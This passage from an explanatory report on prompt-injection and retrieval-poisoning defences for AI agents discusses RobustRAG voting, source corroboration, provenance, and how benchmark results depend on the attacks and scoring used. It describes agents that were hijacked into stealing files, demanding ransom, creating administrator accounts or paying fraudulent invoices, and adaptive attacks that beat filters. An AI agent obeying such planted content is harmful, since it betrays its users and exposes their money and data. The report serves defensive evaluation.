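2. A program extracts the keywords from each answer. It counts a keyword only once per answer, so a passage can't gain votes by repeating itself.
3. The program discards keywords that appear in too few answers.
4. The model writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passage.

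If *n* passages produced an answer, a keyword must appear in at least min(*αn*, *β*) of them to survive step 3. The developer chooses *α* and *β*. A second version, meant for longer answers, combines the model's predictions for each next word instead of counting keywords.

Suppose the agent looks up the bouquet this way, with *α* at 0.5 and *β* at 4. In the first three rows, the attacker has planted three of the ten passages, and the outcome depends on the other seven. In the last row, the attacker controls seven.

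| Genuine passages with $40 | Planted passages with $90 | No answer | Majority vote | Votes needed in RobustRAG | Prices that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0 | $40 | 4 | $40 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | Tie | 3 | Both |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | $90 | 2 | $90 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | $90 | 4 | $90 |

In the first row, the attacker fails however persuasive his three passages are. In the third, the one true source is outvoted, so the program discards the correct price before the model writes its final answer. If that source was the shop itself, the method would have been safer without the vote.

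In a majority vote, the correct answer is guaranteed to win if its lead over the runner-up among the genuine passages is larger than the number of planted passages. If there are three planted passages and all seven genuine ones say $40, the lead is 7, so $40 wins. Honest mistakes make the attacker's job easier. If five genuine pages list $40 but two still list last year's price of $38, the lead is only 3, and the attacker can force a tie at five votes each by backing $38.

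RobustRAG has a similar but more complicated guarantee for keywords. On one set of questions about current events, it answered 71% correctly with no attack, slightly more than an ordinary system's 69%. For 38% of the questions, Xiang, Wu and colleagues could prove that the answer would be correct whatever the attacker wrote. Their experiments mostly assumed one planted passage among ten, and the models are now old. But a cleverer passage can't break the proof, because it depends on counting votes and not on how well a model resists persuasion.

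Separating the passages makes it harder to answer questions that need facts from two of them. The software can put several passages in each group to give the model more information, but that leaves fewer groups to vote, so one planted passage spoils a larger share of them. This may explain why the method did worse on HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require facts from two articles. In the tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, up to 44% of attacks on that set still succeeded. Dahal and Xiong adapted the keyword vote and found that their version prevented 15 false answers on HotpotQA but introduced 15 others. On a second set of simpler questions, it reduced the number of false answers by 22 in 100.

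### Several sources, one attacker

Xiang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that no method, and not even a person, could find the right answer from the passages alone unless the useful genuine ones outnumber the planted ones. They consider it unlikely that an attacker would control most of a trusted search engine's top results. That is reasonable for popular questions, but less so for the price of one bouquet at one shop, because there may be few genuine pages about it.

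An attacker can also make a single claim look like broad agreement by repeating it under different names, so that a system counts one source as several separate confirmations. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes a test for AI systems that write research reports. The test's documents appear under different institutions' names, and some read like forum posts and others like academic papers, but they all repeat the same false conclusion and false figures.

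The danger grows as planted passages fill more of the search results. Dahal and Xiong tested a system that retrieved five passages per question. Despite the keyword vote, the model endorsed the false answer for 38% of the HotpotQA questions when they planted one passage per question and 71% when they planted five. A detector that looked for unusual search scores caught 59 of 60 false answers with one planted passage but none with five, presumably because a planted passage no longer stood out from the rest.

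Corroboration therefore depends on counting independent origins rather than documents. If the firm discovers that one person owns three of the sites, it can count all three as one vote. Two genuine pages would then outvote the three planted ones two to one. But ownership is easy to hide, and honest websites also copy from each other, so ten genuine pages may all repeat one shop's typing error.

Spreading the evidence among several agents can make a system easier to mislead if no component compares all of it. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), researchers wrote false claims based on news articles, and GPT-4.1 recognised every one as false when it had the full article. The researchers then gave each agent in a group only part of the true evidence, and gave one malicious agent the false claim. Together, the honest agents had enough evidence to refute the claim, but the malicious agent could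 still shift them towards its position.

### Proof of origin and proof of truth

When only a few sources contain the answer, the firm can consider who published them as well as how many there are. If it gives the shop's own page five votes and every unknown page one, the shop's page beats three planted pages by five to three, even if no other genuine page has the price. But an attacker who breaks into the shop's website gets those five votes.

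A source's reputation is also a poor guide to its accuracy when many people can edit it. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Xiang, Wu and colleagues don't count search rank or a document's date as reliable evidence, because attackers can manipulate both.

Checking provenance solves part of the problem. If the shop digitally signs its price list, the agent can verify that the list came from the holder of the shop's key and that nobody has changed it since. This stops an attacker who alters the page on its way to the agent or publishes an imitation. But the signature would still be valid if the shop had made a mistake, or if a criminal had stolen the key and signed a false list.

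In the invoice example, too, a valid signature on the cleaning company's email would be good evidence that the email came from the company's account, but it would not prove that 4471 is the company's bank account, because the criminal may have taken over the mailbox. A matching note in the assistant's memory would not be a second source if the assistant copied it from that email. An employee can check the account number independently by calling the cleaning company on a phone number the firm had before the email arrived.

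The user asked the agent to pay Joe back for the bouquet, so the correct amount is what Joe paid. Even an authentic and accurate price list on the shop's website may not show that amount, because Joe may have bought the flowers at a discount. His receipt is better evidence, but he supplies it himself, so for a large sum the firm might also want to see the charge on his card statement.

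## Whether security tests measure the whole system

A firm choosing a defence usually has only published scores to go by. Each score applies to one combination of model, software, attacks and scoring rules, and changing any of these can affect the score more than adding the defence did.

### The model, the filter and the complete agent

Researchers can test a model alone, a model with a filter, or a complete agent with its tools, memory and permission checks. If the model already resists attacks, a useless filter can appear effective. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models. With no defence, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so its success rate would be close to zero with any filter added. To find out what the filter contributes, a firm needs to compare results on the same cases with and without it.

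Tests of single agents also miss what happens between agents. Chu points out that common benchmarks don't assess how a compromise spreads through a network of agents. An invoice assistant could score well on such a benchmark and still pass 4471 to the bookkeeping agent.

### New attacks and repeated attempts

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), showed how much a test result depends on the attacker. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes AgentDojo tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to the benchmark's attacks.

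The institute's staff and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the tasks in AgentDojo's office workplace and tested them on tasks they had held back, so they can't have succeeded just by fitting their text to particular requests. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces.

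A second experiment measured repeated attempts on five injection tasks. On average, attacks succeeded 57% of the time with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of succeeding, the probability that the agent would resist all 25 would be 0.43^25, or less than one in a billion. The agent must therefore have resisted some attacks almost every time, while others succeeded easily.

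Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, which Narisetty and colleagues cite, show a similar pattern:

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The attack success rate for a single attempt gives a fair estimate for ten attempts but a poor one for a hundred, so a firm that expects many attempts should test that many. With enough attempts, some attack usually works. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants broke all 13 models at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

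An average success rate can also obscure how serious the successful attacks are. The five tasks in the January 2025 experiment ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. Because the average counts these equally, CAISI recommends reporting each injection task separately. Running a malicious script, for example, often succeeded and was very damaging.

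### What the attacker has to know

An attacker doesn't need to know which defence a firm uses. Ma and colleagues built an automated attacker that learned only whether its injections had worked, and gave it six rounds to improve each one. A criminal could get similar feedback by seeing whether money arrives in his account. These are the attack success rates on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
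|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, a classifier | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter, which removes suspicious text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI, a classifier | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT, which checks departures from a plan | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The results also depended on how much the user left for outside text to decide. A request to change an address can contain every detail, but a request to pay a bill in a file relies on the file for the amount and recipient. A request to do everything on an online to-do list lets whoever wrote the list choose the actions. With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attack succeeded in 54.2% of cases where the request left the choice of action open and 17.3% of cases where the request was complete. A benchmark with many complete requests will therefore make a filter look safer than it would be for a firm whose staff delegate more.

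Comparing fixed and adaptive attacks can overstate how much adaptive attacks weaken a defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against defences that fixed attacks rarely beat. But it tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones, which take more resources to run, on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, so some of the increase may come from the choice of cases.

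### What counts as a success

*AutoPI* (2026) reports that agent benchmarks, including AgentDojo, usually use a program to judge whether an attack worked. The program's designer has to decide what to look for. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) lists tests that count a privacy leak, the choice of an attacker's tool, or a harmful action after the agent retrieves a poisoned memory, so a 10% success rate means something different in each.

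Scoring rules can also misjudge useful work. *Indirect Prompt Injections* found AgentDojo cases in which the planted text removed information the agent needed, so even an agent that ignored the attack would fail the user's task. In another case, the agent had to send someone a summary, and the benchmark failed it for sending two messages, even if one was correct.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* criticises four of the five benchmarks it examined for relying mainly on exact matches with a final state or function call. It recommends evaluating the agent's whole series of actions. In the invoice system, a test that checked only the final bank balance would not detect that the assistant had emailed a contract to a stranger.

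### How a rigid defence can look good

Xiang and colleagues take their count of six AgentDojo tasks that need a change of plan or policy from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). A defence that forbids every change of plan would make the agent fail at most those six of the 97 tasks, a loss of 6.2 percentage points of utility. Costa and colleagues used a different definition and counted 20 tasks in which the agent must learn something before choosing its next step. By either count, a fixed plan suits most of the benchmark's tasks.

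The standard attacks also favor agents that set their plan in advance, because most try to add a tool call that the plan doesn't contain. Xiang and colleagues argue that benchmarks should also include attacks that change a value inside a legitimate call, such as making the agent send $1,000 instead of $100. They warn that combining simple tasks with fixed attacks gives a false sense of utility and security. CaMeL's small loss of utility on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence of how much it would lose on work that often requires a new plan.

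AgentDyn tries to fill this gap with 60 tasks and 560 attack cases. Every task requires the agent to change its plan and to follow at least one helpful instruction from outside, such as a checkout page's request to log in. The tasks are also longer:

| Average per user task | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 3.49 | 7.10 |
| Available tools | 19.87 | 33.33 |
| Applications involved | 1.38 | 3.17 |

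Li and colleagues report that almost all of the ten defences they tested were either insecure or blocked too much legitimate work. CaMeL and DRIFT lost much of their utility because they depend on an initial plan. ProtectAI and PIGuard cut utility to nearly zero because they failed to distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. Progent also did much worse because accurate permissions are harder to write when there are more tools.

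AgentDyn is at the opposite extreme from AgentDojo, because all its tasks need a new plan. Most real jobs probably fall between the two, and the tasks of an assistant that mainly pays routine bills may be closer to AgentDojo's. AgentDyn corrects the weakness in AgentDojo's tasks, but it keeps another weakness by using AgentDojo's fixed attack by default.

### Long tasks in INFUSE

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents that work by typing commands into an isolated computer. Its 40 tasks include fixing bugs, installing software and organising files. The researchers wrote 56 attack scenarios, with goals such as stealing keys or creating an administrator account, and planted the attacks in files, settings and other text the agent would encounter. They ran 19 models and recorded 41,824 runs under attack, 26,220 of them without a defence.

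A language model judged that attacks succeeded in 19.6% of the undefended runs, averaged across models. The rate was 15.4% when measured by fixed checks for concrete evidence, such as a changed file. The judge often counted attacks where the agent had started to obey the injected instructions but hadn't finished, which the fixed checks didn't count. The fixed checks sometimes counted an attack as successful when the agent had happened to do something similar for its legitimate task.

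Neither measure is fully reliable. People also labelled a sample of the runs and found that the agent had complied in 60 of them. The judge missed 24 of those 60. The sample deliberately included many disputed runs, so the judge probably misses a smaller share overall.

Attack success rates, as counted by the judge, ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A spending limit cut Sonnet's runs short, so its low rate isn't evidence of resistance. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 26.3% of the time, but it completed the user's task in 94.3% of its attacked runs, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would rarely have noticed anything wrong.

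Nguyen and colleagues compared defences on five models, using 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable:

| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Reminders to follow only the user's request | 14.3% |
| Labels around outside text | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing outside text | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard, a safety classifier | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 44.0% |

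The reminders did best, but their effect on utility varied. They raised the share of tasks completed by 42.4 percentage points with one model and lowered it by 16.9 with another. For four of the five models, the researchers tested the first three defences on only seven tasks, so the averages don't all cover the same cases. The attacks also didn't adapt to the defences, and adaptive attackers had already beaten similar reminders in "The Attacker Moves Second".

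In a separate comparison, training reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 11.5% for its Meta SecAlign version, and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the 70-billion-parameter versions. Controls modelled on Progent and CaMeL brought no clear reduction. However, the researchers had adapted these controls to free-form commands and hadn't rebuilt the full CaMeL system, so the result is evidence only against their adaptations.

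Models that took more steps on ordinary tasks also tended to be more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.50. Within a single model, the length of a run was not correlated with vulnerability. Nguyen and colleagues stress that these associations are not causal, so a firm has no reason to expect that limiting its agent's steps would make the agent safer.

The researchers then replayed 456 successful combinations of task and attack in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, using the same models. Only 102, or 22.4%, succeeded again. The software around a model can therefore change its score considerably. But the tools aren't necessarily four or five times safer, because some of these attacks might also have failed if repeated in the original software, and other attacks that had failed there might work in the commercial tools.

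### Progent in five tests

Narisetty and colleagues examined defences outside the model in June 2026. They objected that researchers had mostly tested such defences against fixed attacks, the same method that had made weaker defences look strong. Their own experiment covered one defence, Progent, on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They used three of AgentDojo's workplaces, with eight user tasks in each, and ran the whole test three times:

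| Measure | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the attacks, but it greatly reduced utility and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one, which suggests that the adaptive attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge this and say their result is consistent with such defences being harder to beat but doesn't prove it. They build security tools of this kind, and their study hasn't been peer reviewed.

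The averages are based on little data. In the office workplace, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so a third of the test couldn't show whether Progent helped. In the Slack workplace, each of eight user tasks was paired with each of five injection tasks, giving 40 cases. Progent's rates there of 10.8% and 4.2% amount to about four and two successful attacks.

Five groups have now measured Progent's effect in different conditions:

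| Test | Attacks | Success rate without Progent | Success rate with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent's developers, AgentDojo | Fixed | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentSys's developers, AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini | Fixed | 30.7% | 7.2% |
| Narisetty and colleagues, AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 25.8% | 4.2% |
| Ma and colleagues, AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini | Adaptive | 52.4% | 7.7% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, command line with GPT-4o-mini | Fixed | 46.5% | 43.0% |

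On AgentDojo, Progent helped in all four tests, including one with a reasonably strong adaptive attacker. In the command-line test, an adapted version of Progent made little difference. A policy can easily forbid a payment tool, but a command line can do almost anything, so the same kind of policy is much harder to apply to it. A firm should therefore give more weight to a test that used its own kind of tools than to the lowest number in the table.

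### A test for the invoice assistant

The firm can also test its own assistant. The test should include the whole system as it will operate in practice: the model, filters, payment rules, memory, bookkeeping agent and employees who approve payments. The bank connection should be a copy that moves no money. Repeating the same cases with one defence switched off at a time would show what each defence contributes.

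Suppose the firm prepares 200 legitimate tasks. Most are routine bills, but 40 require a change of plan, for example because a supplier has moved its portal or really has changed its bank. The firm reports results on these 40 separately, because an assistant that completed every routine bill but refused every change would still score 80% overall.

The firm also prepares 100 scenarios aimed at payments and 100 aimed at private data. Some contain injected instructions, while others contain only false facts, such as 4471 or an inflated amount. Testers who know the defences develop their attacks on separate practice scenarios, as in the January 2025 tests, and then attempt each of the 200 test scenarios ten times. To test memory, the firm sends 50 contaminated emails and follows each with 20 runs that contain no new attack.

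The results in the last column are invented:

| Measure | What the firm counts | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Tasks finished correctly with no harmful side effects | All 200 legitimate tasks, including any the assistant refused | 176 of 200 (88%) |
| Unauthorised payments | Scenarios with a wrong recipient or amount in at least one of ten attempts | 100 payment scenarios | 4 of 100 (4%) |
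| Data disclosed | Scenarios in which a marked private record reached an outsider in at least one of ten attempts | 100 data scenarios | 2 of 100 (2%) |
| Spread to memory | Later runs that acted on the contaminated content | 1,000 later runs | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) |
| Detection time | Hours from the first harmful action to the first correct alert | All 12 compromised scenarios | Median of 13 hours |
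| Recovery | Scenarios in which staff removed every contaminated copy and kept the honest records | All 12 compromised scenarios | 7 of 12 (58%) |

The 12 compromised scenarios are the four with wrong payments, the two with leaks, and the six with contaminated emails that caused the 18 harmful later runs.

The choice of denominator changes several of these results. If the four payment scenarios produced 12 wrong payments in 1,000 attempts, the rate per attempt is 1.2%, not 4%. The firm should report both rates, along with the money it would have lost. The 18 harmful runs are 1.8% of all runs, a rate that covers the whole route from inbox to action. If only 30 of the 50 emails left anything in memory, those 18 runs are 3% of the 600 that could have retrieved it, which shows how the assistant behaves once its memory is contaminated.

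Detection time is easy to understate because undetected attacks have no detection time to record. Suppose staff noticed nine of the 12 compromises, after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 6, 20, 48 and 72 hours. The median of those nine is 3 hours. If the firm counts the three undetected cases as longer than all the others, the median of all 12 is halfway between 6 and 20 hours, or 13. Leaving out undetected cases can also overstate recovery. If the firm recovered from seven of the nine detected compromises and none of the undetected ones, the recovery rate would be 78% of detected cases but 58% of all 12.

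Staff should receive the test alerts mixed in with their normal ones, and the firm should record what share of harmless documents set off an alarm. Chu finds that most published evaluations leave out false alarms, and considers a defence that stops 95% of attacks impractical if it also flags 40% of legitimate behaviour.

Even a perfect result would leave some doubt. If none of *n* independent scenarios succeeds, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the true rate is

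1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If the system passes 100 payment scenarios with no failures, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. To bring that limit down to 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,000 scenarios without a failure. Repeating the same 100 scenarios 30 times wouldn't be enough, because the repeats aren't independent. The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test, so the firm needs new attacks as well as more runs, especially after it changes the model, a filter or a tool.
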